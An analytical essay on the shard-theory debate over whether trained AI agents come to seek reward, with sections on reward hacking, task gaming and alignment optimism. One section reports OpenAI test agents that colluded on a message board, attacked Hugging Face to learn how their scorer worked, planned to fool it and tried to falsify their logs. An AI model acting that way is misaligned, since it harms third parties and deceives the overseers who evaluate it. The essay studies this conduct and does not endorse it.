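His next objection was that a trait can be useful without being reachable. He imagined a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because rifles would give them an enormous advantage. He is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations would give wolves rifles. To predict that, he would have to learn how wolves develop and which mutations are available to them.

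The wolf example shows that this kind of inference can fail, but it does not show that the inference fails for reward. How easily a network could come to seek reward depends on what it has already learned. A wolf has nothing that could gradually become a rifle, whereas a language model has been trained on text about exams, graders and test scores before its reinforcement learning begins. The wolf analogy is weakest for pretrained language models, which Turner had left out of his July essay.

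Turner accepted that selection can work without knowledge of the mechanism if the trait varies visibly among the candidates. But trainers can't see how an agent will behave in situations outside its training. He compared them to someone hiring a dogsitter. The owner can turn away anyone who steals during the interview but can't watch what the sitter does alone in the house, so the interview removes a few thieves and misses the careful ones.

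### The glitch that nobody finds

Another participant replied that agents at least maximise reward in the situations they trained on, since that is what training selects for. Turner denied this too. He pointed out that DQN, an early system for playing Atari games, still died in them, and he doubted that the chess program AlphaZero played perfectly. He then imagined that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, could collect a million units of reward by triggering a glitch with an exact sequence of 300 actions. Training would not select for an agent that uses the glitch, because it updates the agent only on what the agent actually did.

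The mathematics of policy-gradient training supports him. If τ is one possible course of play and R(τ) is its reward, the average update is proportional to

Σ π(τ) · R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)

where π(τ) is the probability that the agent plays that way. Suppose that the agent chooses at random among ten actions at each step. The right 300 actions then have a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, and even a reward of a million leaves them a weight of only 10⁻²⁹⁴. In practice the agent never tries the sequence, so it has no effect at all.

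Turner granted that an agent might find the glitch if training lasted long enough, but he suspected that it might settle into its existing strategies before finding it. For example, if the chance of finding the glitch starts at one in a million per game and halves every thousand games, the agent has only about a 0.14 percent chance of ever finding it.

This example counts against the idea that training produces agents that get as much reward as possible. It is weaker evidence against Chan, whose argument requires only that pursuing reward gets an agent more reward than the alternatives it has tried. An agent that reasons about how trainers score it can also look for a cheat, so it doesn't have to find the 300 actions by chance.

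### Stopping early

Byrnes raised a different objection to Chan, arguing that programmers don't want reward hacking and so will try to choose training methods that avoid it. Even if each training run pushes an agent towards the highest reward, the programmers can design the run so that the agent never reaches it.

Chan asked how developers would know when to stop training. He argued that if they stop when a second measure of good behaviour is high, they select for the sum of the training reward and the second measure, and an agent could exploit that sum too. He also expected some developers to train and evaluate on a single measure, because systems generally do better at a task when trained on it directly.

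Turner thought that early stopping and training on a sum were very different. Training on the sum of the training reward R₁ and the second measure R₂ changes the weights by α(R₁ + R₂)∇ log π, whereas early stopping changes them by αR₁∇ log π and uses R₂ only to decide which version of the network to keep. If the programmers choose the best of 12 runs, they apply at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Turner thought this was far too little to conclude that they had selected for the sum. He was right about the strength of the effect, but Chan's worry doesn't depend entirely on it, since programmers who rely on a second measure will keep any agent that happens to get a misleadingly high score on it.

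One reader suggested an experiment in which researchers would treat one reward model as the true standard and train two imperfect copies on limited samples from it. They would train an agent on one copy, use the other to decide when to stop, and then score the agent by the true standard. This would show how much early stopping helps, but not what the agent wants.

Chan and his critics also disagreed about convergence, the point at which further training no longer changes the agent. Chan thought the dispute was about what reinforcement learning does in general, and said Byrnes's objection would be much stronger if proponents meant only that developers would never train until convergence. Byrnes answered that convergence doesn't exist in the real world, because there is always something new to discover. Like Turner, he thought developers might keep an AI from tampering with its reward until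 it understood enough to avoid the temptation by itself.

Turner added that an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and that the convergence theorems fail if an agent can set its own learning rate to zero. He also asked what infinite training data would contain, since different mixtures of experience could produce different agents. These are good reasons not to rely on the theorems. But the plan to raise an AI away from temptation works only if the AI already has values it wants to protect from reward, which Chan doubted.

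Chan still thought reward hacking was quite likely to appear by default, though nowhere near inevitable. Byrnes had just proposed calling it a possible but not inevitable failure, so by then the two disagreed mostly about how likely it was.

### Two to five percent, and sixty

The participant who had said that agents maximise reward in training also thought it very plausible that trained agents would go on maximising reward, or something highly correlated with it, after training. In support, the participant pointed out that an agent trained on an Atari game usually still scores well from a different starting position, and that image classifiers recognise pictures they have never seen.

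Turner agreed that networks often generalise in ways people recognise, but generalising towards reward in particular was, he said, a different matter. He gave two rough probabilities:

| What the agent ends up doing | Turner's estimate |
|---|---|
| It decides mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, such as the number stored in the computer's memory | About 2 to 5 percent |
| It cares about reward for its own sake at least somewhat, for example by choosing more reward when all else is equal | About 60 percent |

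Turner thought it more likely than not that agents would care about reward at least a little, but very unlikely that they would care mainly about it. These estimates are compatible because the first outcome includes the second. He believed that people care about reward at least a little, though he felt confused about people and said he could change his mind fairly easily.

Turner's claim was much weaker than "agents never care about reward". The July essay had already allowed for a secondary interest in reward, but most people remember its title, "Reward is not the optimization target", which omits that qualification. Critics also overstate the essay's claim. One wrote on LessWrong that the essay applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that reward *is* the target for humans and language models, which is why Claude, Anthropic's model, hacks its rewards. The criticism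 about scope is fair, since Turner had narrowed the essay in 2023. The claim about humans and language models needs evidence about the models' goals, and someone replied by asking for a theorem or a paper.

The other participant clarified that they meant agents would pursue some plausible extension of the training reward, such as going to the coin or going right in CoinRun. Turner accepted that an agent trained to reach coins would tend to earn more reward in new levels than an untrained one. He called this a weak, correlational prediction, and thought it more useful to ask which stand-ins for reward the agent had learned to value. By then they agreed about most of the behaviour, but not about whether "maximising reward" described it well.

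### Newer selection arguments

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, later made a selection argument that takes Turner's first objection into account. It starts from three competing predictions: that powerful AIs will pursue reward, that reward will build many context-dependent patterns into them, and that they may end up with almost any long-term goal. Each prediction is justified by the claim that an AI with those motives would behave in ways that training rewards.

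The model defines a motivation by its effects. A reward-seeking motivation "votes" for actions that the AI believes will lead to high reward, much as a shard bids for plans. This is only a way to predict behaviour, and nothing inside the network has to correspond to the motivation. In one example, a coding agent earns reward for the tests its program passes and for a score from another AI. Patterns that help it earn more of that reward will have more influence once developers deploy it. An agent can do well because it wants reward, because it has a jumble of useful habits, or because it behaves well only to gain power later.

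Selection narrows the possibilities but, as Turner had argued, can't pick out the reward seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a further reason to take reward-seeking seriously, which is that the goal is simple and leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. But the same reason makes several similar goals plausible.

Chan's premise about varied tasks also has a modern version. A comment on *Physics of RL* says the paper formalises why training in many environments might favour patterns that are useful everywhere. Suppose an agent trains on 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced only on that kind, while the habit of working out how to earn reward could be reinforced on all 100. This holds only if what the agent learns about reward in one environment carries over to the others. A habit of following instructions might be just as general.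 The comment adds that an agent which reasons about reward may explore better strategies, even if it reasons badly at first. That partly answers Turner's point about the glitch, because such an agent wouldn't be searching at random.

These arguments do not settle what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which were central to the argument between Turner and Soares about diamonds. It also notes that two AIs that behave the same way in training can act radically differently after deployment if their motives differ.

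### Cheating on a task and wanting reward

The dispute resumed in 2025 after language models cheated on their tasks. Turner argued that the cheating didn't show that reward was the models' target, and complained that people misremembered his 2022 essay as conflicting with such behavior. The essay was not about specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the wording of its objective without doing what the designers wanted.

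*Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a similar distinction, although it puts more weight on reward seekers than Turner does. It divides reward hacking into two phenomena. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other. For example, a model might learn to flatter people because flattery earned reward, without ever reasoning about reward. Another might cheat on a coding test in order to pass, although training never rewarded that trick.

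Neither phenomenon requires a model to value reward for its own sake. Flattery learned in this way fits the view of reward as a chisel, and Chan's approximation also predicts it. Cheating on a test comes closer to Chan's prediction, because the model may be thinking about how its work will be scored. But it may want a good score only because it thinks that is the task.

### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

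In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

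The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that required each agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string, or flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

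Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but they found many passages in which agents planned how to fool the scorer.

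This is strong evidence for the behaviour Chan predicted. Turner's trash robot doesn't think about its reward button while it works, but these agents thought at length about their scorer and how to get a better score from it, so whatever kept wolves from evolving rifles did not prevent this reasoning.

The agents' study of the scorer is weaker evidence that they valued reward for its own sake. According to their instructions, any other way of getting the flag would fail, so an agent that only wanted to complete its assignment also had a reason to study the scorer. The score was also a benchmark result, not the reward used to train them. The agents were wrong about how to get a perfect score, too. OpenAI hadn't set up a check of the transcripts, so they could have got one by submitting the flags they had calculated. This mistake is little evidence about their motives, since an agent can want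 a score and misjudge how to get it, but it shows how far an agent interested in its score can be from maximising it.

Some agents also gave up their own chances in order to help others. Several set up scripts that would send information about the scorer to the message board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then agreed when others urged it to. An agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing by this. But many of the volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing a flag they hadn't earned, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. The agent that first proposed the scripts removed its own shortly before submitting, because it thought the script was too risky for its task. It seems to have cared about both its own result and its peers, which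 fits Turner's 60 percent better than it fits an agent devoted to reward. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, so their helpfulness may have been a trained habit.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, but they discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning, seemingly unworried that the scorer might read it. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues suggested that the agents might have learned in training not to worry about it, though they might instead have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge. If training was the cause, the agents were careful about what reward had acted on and careless about what it hadn't, as the chisel view would predict. But a reward seeker that had learned that scorers ignore reasoning would have been just as careless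 about its own. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to trace how the behaviour developed during training, which was outside the scope of the investigation.

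## The reading that alignment will be easy

Shard theory's reputation for promising easy alignment owes much to Pope, one of its proponents. In late 2023 he and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, published the essay "AI is easy to control". They argued in its introduction that "it will be easy to instill our values into an AI". Steven Byrnes notes in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent.

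Critics usually attributed a milder claim to the theory. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), by the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, argued that if a plan based on shard theory seemed to need little more work, readers had overlooked its hardest steps. Steiner didn't accuse anyone of calling alignment easy. One LessWrong commenter worried that Turner wanted to go from calling shard theory useful to calling it the solution. A reader of an earlier essay by Pope, *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), took its point to be that "alignment might not be so hard".

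So critics did not invent this reading. Pope argued for optimism and described shard theory as his own view of alignment in the same essay, and some of Turner's remarks point the same way. But "easy" could mean any of four things:

- The process that forms values is simple to describe.
- The process is robust, so most of the designs that trainers might reasonably choose would produce acceptable values.
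- Researchers already know how to steer the process towards the values they want.
- AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Pope openly defended the first and last of these. Turner thought the second might be true, and neither he nor Udell claimed the third in 2022.

### A simple process with a complicated product

Pope wrote his earlier essay in response to a podcast in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 percent. He thought that "human value formation is not that complex" and works on much the same principles as deep learning. He mostly wanted to show that Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking alignment impossible with current methods were wrong, and he didn't offer a new method to solve the problems Yudkowsky raised.

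One of those reasons was Yudkowsky's argument that evolution had shaped people to want foods such as honey and gazelle meat, but that when ice cream came along, they wanted it even more. He took this to show that optimising for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Pope explained it much as he had explained the baby and the juice. He said that ice cream strongly activates inborn reward circuits, so a taste for it is just what one would expect from reinforcement learning.

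Pope concluded that to prevent a similar failure, trainers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He wrote "That's all it would take", and anyone who stopped reading there would think he was calling alignment easy. He then added that he wasn't saying this was easy, because trainers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

The advice is also incomplete, because the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin even though its trainers never rewarded a bad action.

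Pope's case on AXRP for studying human values relied on those values being poorly understood. He compared two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces everything the camera can record but loses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. A painter who paints a second version will get many details wrong but will preserve some qualities that nobody thought to measure. Nobody has a full list of what human values contain, so Pope wanted AI to form its values by a process as close as possible to the one people use.

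Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that getting a good camera is much easier than learning to paint, and that the camera gives finer control. Pope agreed that the analogy failed there, and said that nothing in AI corresponded to the camera because no working alternative to deep learning existed. But his argument still makes sense only if values are too complicated to write down. He thought the process that produces values was simple, but that the values themselves were complicated.

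The argument also requires AI training to resemble human learning closely enough. Pope pointed out that both consist mostly of learning to predict, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning that directs what was learned. He also cited a recent method that used human preferences throughout a language model's pretraining, and he thought this method was closer to how reward works over a person's lifetime.

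Wei Dai, a longtime participant in discussions of alignment, doubted that this was close enough. Even people develop different values when their genes and surroundings differ, and he expected an AI's equivalents of both to lie far outside the human range. He also pointed out that people are at least partly selfish, a trait no one wants to copy, and asked why an AI trained this way would be different.

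Wei Dai distinguished shard theory as a model of human values from a plan to build AI that acquires its own values in a similar way. The model seemed fine to him, pending research on how well it fits, but he worried about the plan. The person he was answering liked shard theory as an attempt at an accurate and conceptually simple description of human values, but was unsure whether it offered much insight into how to give an AI the values people want. A sympathetic reader could therefore accept that the process by which values form is simple without believing that anyone can control it.

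### Could value formation be robust without anyone knowing?

Steiner first titled his post "Shard theory alignment requires magic". He used "magic" to remind researchers that they don't know how to do certain steps. Turner downvoted the post because he thought most people would take the title to mean that the theory needed something impossible. After some argument, Steiner gave in and changed "magic" to "free parameters", meaning choices that the theory leaves to the trainers. The post had defined "magic" from the start, but many people would have seen only the title, so Turner's complaint prevented a distortion.

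The choices Steiner had in mind include how difficult to make the training tasks. If the tasks are too simple, the AI can learn habits that have nothing to do with people. If they become difficult too quickly, it may learn crude habits that are only better than nothing. He compared this to learning chess by repeatedly playing the program Stockfish, with a reward for each captured piece. The student would learn to capture pieces but would still lose the games. Trainers would also have to decide which people the AI should be kind to, over what timescale, and how to reward its choices in ethical dilemmas.

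Trainers would also have to choose when the AI begins to reflect on its values. If it starts too early, it may protect simple goals that nobody wanted, and if it starts too late, it may already have begun to exploit mistakes in the reward function. Steiner did not know how trainers could recognise the right moment or make the AI wait for it.

Turner answered that he had raised most of these questions himself, including in the diamond story. He wasn't convinced there was a narrow range of acceptable difficulty with failure on either side. He also thought it "quite plausible" that shard theory needed little more work, because "value formation really is that easy / robust".

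Steiner asked how anyone could learn that this was true. Turner said he hadn't assigned it a high probability. He meant that the obvious ways of training an AI might work, even though nobody could yet justify believing so. He therefore preferred to say "It is not known to me that I know how to solve alignment" rather than that he didn't know how. He also said that alignment might be easy for reasons unrelated to shards, or because agents reliably acquire many values, several of which involve caring about people. Only the second would count in favour of shard theory.

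The distinction is sound, but it offers little reassurance to anyone deciding whether to train a powerful AI. They need grounds for confidence before training starts, and Turner agreed that becoming highly confident would take more information.

Steiner then made his objection more precise. A process is never robust in general, only to a certain range of choices, and the choices people make depend on how well they understand the problem. With a textbook from the future, trainers might find the right choices obvious. Without one, they would probably get some wrong, and the chance of success would fall exponentially. Suppose that trainers have to make ten independent choices and that each has a 90 percent chance of being good enough. The chance that all ten are good enough is

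0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each choice had a 99 percent chance of going well, the chance that all of them would go well is about 0.90. The calculation assumes that one bad choice is enough to ruin the outcome. Turner's picture of an AI with many values gives some reason to doubt this, because a mistake that spoils one friendly value might leave others intact. But a single choice, such as when the AI starts to reflect, could affect all of them.

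Pope offered more direct evidence for robustness in his essay on Yudkowsky. He argued that AIs built in the near future would be less varied than people imagine, because developers would train them with similar learning processes on mostly human text. He cited research in which parts of separately trained networks worked together without retraining, and an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting 40 parameters in a network with almost 30 million. He added that machine learning is unusually forgiving of changes. Training usually still works if developers double a model's size and change nothing else, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice as large may explode.

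All this is evidence about how networks represent the world and how well they perform, but it is weaker evidence about their goals. A burglar and a locksmith may understand locks in the same way but use that knowledge for different ends. Pope also thought that data would shape an AI's mind more than the details of its architecture. If he was right, the content of the training tasks matters a great deal, which was the starting point for Steiner's questions.

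The boldest claim in the discussion of Steiner's post came from a self-described "big shard-alignment fan", who thought that almost any human-friendly values would be enough to stop an AI from killing everyone, and that something roughly right would be "very easy to find". Turner did not say this. The commenter agreed that reflection would cause huge problems that nobody knew how to solve, but doubted that an AI's values would lock in, because the commenter's own moral views kept changing.

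Steiner replied that by "lock-in" he meant whatever stops an agent from sliding into maximising its reward. He compared this to people avoiding heroin, but did not think that a person's success at that showed that an AI would succeed too.

### Easier than the alternatives

The 2022 texts count strongly against the idea that shard theorists thought they already knew how to steer an AI's values. Udell's plan in *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022), published two weeks after his overview, began with acquiring that knowledge. Researchers would master the theory of how trained systems form values and develop tools for examining those values through a model's chain of thought. They would then use what they had learned to give a powerful language model a value such as niceness, and have the model help with the rest of the alignment problem. Udell added that this was "easier said than done".

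Soares told Udell that a summary of this kind didn't persuade him. He wanted to see that shard theorists recognised the difficulties and had a plan they expected to overcome them. Thomas Kwa took this up in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022). He and Udell wrote down one version of the plan, which they did not necessarily expect to work, and spent an hour looking for ways it might fail. Kwa concluded that the remaining problems seemed pretty hard and weren't clearly easier than inner and outer alignment.

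Turner strongly disagreed with the comparison. He thought inner and outer alignment both go against the way minds tend to develop, while shard theory aimed to address "a hard problem more naturally". Kwa accepted that this was reasonable from Turner's point of view and narrowed his claim to say only that shard theory wasn't clearly much easier if the inner and outer split was as valid as its defenders believed.

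Even while disagreeing with Kwa, Turner called alignment a hard problem and claimed that shard theory offered a better way to approach it. He made a similar comparison to Wei Dai, writing that networks with many separate influences on their decisions "seem much easier to align and much safer for humans". Leaving out the comparison changes his claim from "easier" to "easy". His remark to Soares that "we don't need" a new alignment technique can be misread in the same way, as can the heading of Chan's thesis 8, which calls goal misgeneralization no problem for alignment.

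Pope came closer to saying that researchers already had the right tools. He expected most advances in AI to remain compatible with existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine its reward. He thought adapting these methods would mostly involve "ordinary engineering challenges". He also argued that training an AI to have good values is unlike computer security, where attackers adapt to any defence. He therefore considered a technique that produced an AI with good values 99 percent of the time "very close to a full alignment solution".

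He didn't say that anyone had such a technique, and he was imagining that developers used it once. If they used it for 100 systems, and its failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how much harm one badly aligned system could do. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a brief response to Pope and Belrose's essay, gives the pessimistic view that if you get it wrong you die, so you can't give the AI a bad rating and train it again.

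Pope's confidence also applied only to some goals. Yudkowsky had proposed a test in which an AI must copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world. Pope objected that nobody could raise a person to care only about doing that. He thought that in deep learning, how easily trainers can instil a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. They have countless examples of people acting on human values, but none of people copying strawberries. Pope told AXRP that he doubted there was any method for aligning an AI to an arbitrary goal.

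A critic who shows that shard theory can't produce an AI that copies strawberries has not contradicted Pope. But examples that show an AI how to behave well don't guarantee that it will do so when nobody can check. Pope himself asked whether an AI trained to act nicely under supervision would keep doing so without it, and called this sort of question one of the most fundamental in alignment.

### From good values to low risk

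The estimates of 5 percent and 1 percent are the clearest evidence of optimism by a proponent of shard theory, but they don't measure how hard alignment is, because the chance of catastrophe also depends on what developers do. Developers might stop in time if alignment were hard, and some might not attempt it even if it were easy. The reader who summarized Pope's first essay also noted that Pope seemed to assume the people building AI would be trying to align it. Belrose similarly told Byrnes that the 1 percent estimate excluded misuse.

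Another reader complained that Pope had not explained how he would pay for a "shard-aligned" AI, or how he would prevent other laboratories from making mistakes in the meantime. Someone replied that Pope was instead arguing that the AIs people were likely to build would rarely turn into hostile optimisers, so the world had less need of a careful plan for avoiding them. This seems the fairer interpretation. The essay is a poor guide to what shard theory promises, because most of it argues against particular reasons for pessimism.

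In discussing evolution, for example, Pope divided learning into levels. A person's genome, like an AI's training code, determines how learning happens. The connections in the person's brain, like the AI's weights, store the results. Evolution acts on the genome and passes on almost nothing that an individual has learned. Pope therefore argued that it is misleading to treat modern people as if evolution had trained them in one environment and then released them into another, because they learned their values in the modern one. In his terms, they are a fresh training run, and they unsurprisingly developed different tastes from their ancestors, who learned from different data.

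If Pope is right, the ice cream example does not show that a trained AI will change its behaviour after deployment. However, refuting one argument for danger does not show that AI is safe. Pope's argument doesn't affect the case of the CoinRun agent, which went through one training run and then failed when the researchers moved the coin.

His comparison with computer security is also weaker now. In 2023 he could point out that users, not ChatGPT itself, were trying to break ChatGPT's safeguards. He allowed that a bad enough alignment failure would create an adversarial AI. In 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face planned how to fool the scorer that judged them, so developers can no longer assume that only users will look for weaknesses.

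Sam Marks, another researcher who commented on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, couldn't tell which AIs Pope and Belrose had in mind. He was very optimistic too if they meant language models not much smarter than people, but he worried most about systems much smarter than the smartest people. Belrose, speaking only for herself, argued that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, and that good AIs could do the same with rogue ones. Her argument depends on developers having made enough good AIs, and on those AIs being at least as powerful as the rogue ones.

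### Is a vague plan safer?

Wei Dai's main objection was that people can infer little from a proposal's lack of obvious flaws. He had noticed that concrete alignment proposals seem doomed because people can see how they would fail, while newer and vaguer ones seem more promising only because nobody can predict what they would do or because few people have tried to break them. He had raised a similar worry about an earlier proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano, when it was less developed.

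He then asked Turner how shards would resolve their conflicts, what would happen if one of them contained a distorted version of human values, and what would stop the AI from adopting bad philosophical ideas or spending vast resources on things people don't care about. He didn't want to discourage Turner, but thought it was far too early for others to abandon their own approaches.

Turner called these great points. He said he might one day hit an "obvious shard theory landmine", and wanted to be ready to recognise it. He hadn't meant to tell everyone to work on shard theory. He was more excited when people set aside established views, thought about alignment from first principles and developed their own theories.

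Earlier in the exchange, Turner had explained that he considered it both hopeless and unnecessary to make an AI's values so precise that even the plan it found most appealing, out of all possible plans, would be good for people. But he found it plausible that the outcome would be sensitive to how an AI's friendly shards influenced its decisions. The AI might have to learn many "niceness parameters" before it treated people well, and he wrote that this "might be very hard", which is difficult to reconcile with a promise that alignment will be easy.

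Wei Dai's objection is strongest against the claim that value formation is robust, and the diamond story supports him. Turner described that plan in unusual detail, and within weeks Soares and Wentworth had found problems with its rewards and its account of reflection. A less detailed plan for instilling human values would have been no safer, but it would have given them less to criticise.

In another exchange, Wei Dai asked whether an AI made of shards would eventually maximise a single utility function. Turner thought many would, through an agreement like the values handshake in his diamond story, but that the shards would reject any utility function they could foresee leading to absurd results. For example, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would not choose one that filled half the universe with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones. Turner was therefore less worried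 than Yudkowsky about the unexpected results of powerful optimisation.

Wei Dai answered that shards might not be very intelligent and could choose a bad utility function by mistake. Dai added that the function might suit the AI but not people, or that competition might force AIs to become more like optimisers before they were ready. These are fair objections, because Turner's safeguard excludes only results that the shards can foresee and dislike. It would not exclude a plan that harms people if none of the shards cares about people.

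*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* describes shard theory as holding that "reflective stability will happen by default", and applies Turner's reasoning about diamonds to an AI that wants paperclips. Its suggested counterexample is the nihilist phase that many philosophical teenagers go through, although the phase usually ends quickly. Turner did expect agents to protect their values, but "by default" leaves out his worries about temptation and about shards that lose influence during reflection. Reflective stability would also not be enough to make an AI aligned, since the AI could reliably keep wanting paperclips.

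Wei Dai and Udell also set different standards for success. Udell hoped human values would get at least a small share of the future, so an AI that gave people 1 percent of the universe would be a partial success by that standard. Wei Dai worried about wasted resources and could regard the waste of the other 99 percent as a catastrophe, even if the AI's human shards survived. Burget, raising an objection much like Byrnes's, asked what would stop the AI's other shards from eliminating the human ones.

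## The reading that values are just heuristics

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted that shard theory explained how an AI's shards could become clever at all, whereas Burget and Wei Dai worried about what clever shards might do to one another. In a comment on LessWrong, Ngo wrote that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought that, taken literally, it mostly restated the assumption that a neural network is just a set of heuristics, which many machine-learning researchers start from, especially those sceptical of deep learning. The comment cites an essay Ngo published in late October 2023, so he wrote it no earlier than that. It probably dates from the following winter, since Turner's reply mentions LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, which took place about a year after they appeared.

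### Between a thermostat and an agent

Ngo was less dismissive in the rest of his comment. He thought shards could be a useful idea because they would let researchers describe a gradual range from heuristics to agents. Simple rules would combine into small subagents, which would combine into larger ones that pursued their goals more deliberately. His example was concern for other people's welfare, which begins as one moral feeling among many but can grow into a utilitarian outlook that judges every plan by its results.

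Ngo thought Pope and Turner had come close to this idea and then avoided it. He quoted their September post as saying that shards are "just collections of subshards", and wrote that "the problem is the 'just'". A subshard is one component of a shard, such as the baby's reflex to grab a pouch in front of her. In the same post, Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents and estimate that most are optimizers to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. A thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature, but it can't compare two plans for getting there. Ngo concluded that shard theorists were ignoring the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from them, because they were so determined to rebut the picture of an agent that rationally maximises a single goal.

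The phrase "just a set of heuristics" suggests that the whole is no cleverer than its parts. The September post doesn't say that, although its comparison with thermostats makes the mistake easy. The comparison also covers only "most" shards, and the post doesn't describe the others. A car is "just" a collection of parts in a weaker sense. It contains nothing else, but it can do things that none of its parts can do. Pope and Turner needed only this weaker sense, because in their story the baby's reflexes eventually add up to planning.

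Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), which he cites in the comment, uses the opposite label. It describes shards as "subagents" that encode separate motivations and negotiate over what the agent will pursue. The same careful reader could therefore take the theory to be about little agents on one occasion and about mere heuristics on another.

Turner had explained earlier why he avoided the word "subagents". A reader of the September post asked whether a very complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for earning money on the stock market, wouldn't count as an agent. Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards would not have private world models to consult. He said he hadn't wanted readers to imagine "a bunch of homunculi", or little people inside the head, and that maybe he should have just written that. He also said he felt relatively ignorant about how advanced shards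 behave and lacked the evidence to make his speculations reliable.

He was therefore denying only that each shard has a separate mind, and he left open how purposeful a shard can become.

Another commenter questioned even the narrower denial. They cited a proposal by the neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy that people choose between, say, an apple and a chocolate bar by retrieving memories that bear on the value of each. On their account, the memories are stored in different networks, which have to take turns to influence the decision. The commenter argued that a memory of juice tasting sweet is both part of a shard and a miniature world model, and that it contains nothing about when to say "thank you". This is a reasonable argument that shards hold different information, but it makes them only a little more like agents, because a memory of sweetness doesn't plan.

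### The missing middle

A second critic, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress, was less negative than Ngo. He thought shard theory improved on both earlier models of an AI, as a "bag o' heuristics" and as a rational agent. Alignment researchers had always expected an AI to begin as the first and end as the second, but didn't know what would happen in between. He had already complained, in a comment on Turner's diamond story, that shard theory left the same gap between its first reflexes and its negotiating shards, which have beliefs and desires of their own. In his words, the theory "reproduces it in miniature", since the transition now had to be explained for each shard instead of for the whole agent.

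The 2022 texts do explain some of the middle:

| Stage | Example | Explanation in the 2022 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | The baby grabs a pouch in front of her | Reward strengthens the grab |
| Reflex that uses the world model | She turns round because she represents juice behind her | Reward strengthens the turn along with the grab |
| Planning one step ahead | She makes a movement because she predicts that it will bring a pouch into view | Reward strengthens acting on such predictions |
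| Choosing among longer plans | She works out how to get both the juice and a friendly adult's attention | Shards bid, and learning removes plans that undo themselves |
| Negotiation | The shards settle on a stable set of goals | A values handshake, with no model of the bargaining |

Planning one step ahead is the most useful stage for answering Kokotajlo. Pope and Turner described it as a rule that if the baby predicts a movement will bring a juice pouch into view, she makes that movement. This is still a heuristic, but its condition is a prediction about the future instead of something she can see. It shows how a reflex could turn into a very simple plan without a separate planner.

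Choosing a longer plan is harder. If the baby can make five different movements, she needs five predictions to look one step ahead, but for six steps there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences. She can't use the rule to decide which of these to consider, or how to weigh a plan that gets juice in six steps against one that reaches an adult in two. Calling this comparison "bidding" doesn't explain how it works.

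Turner conceded the gap but said he had more models than he had shared publicly. An applicant to his research training programme had proposed an account of how a shard for novelty forms and a way to study how shards negotiate, though Turner admitted that negotiation comes at the far end of the gap. Turner had also been working on pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program, to show how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect.

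In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Turner responded to another writer's model of how values form. In that model, a mind first acquires many heuristics and then a general-purpose planner that gradually takes control from them. The commenter thought the heuristics would build the planner. Several heuristics might depend on whether the agent can reach the other side of the room, and a network under pressure to stay simple would learn one shared way to work that out rather than five slightly different ones. Shared machinery of this kind could become the planner, and the commenter saw no reason why the heuristics should then lose control of it.

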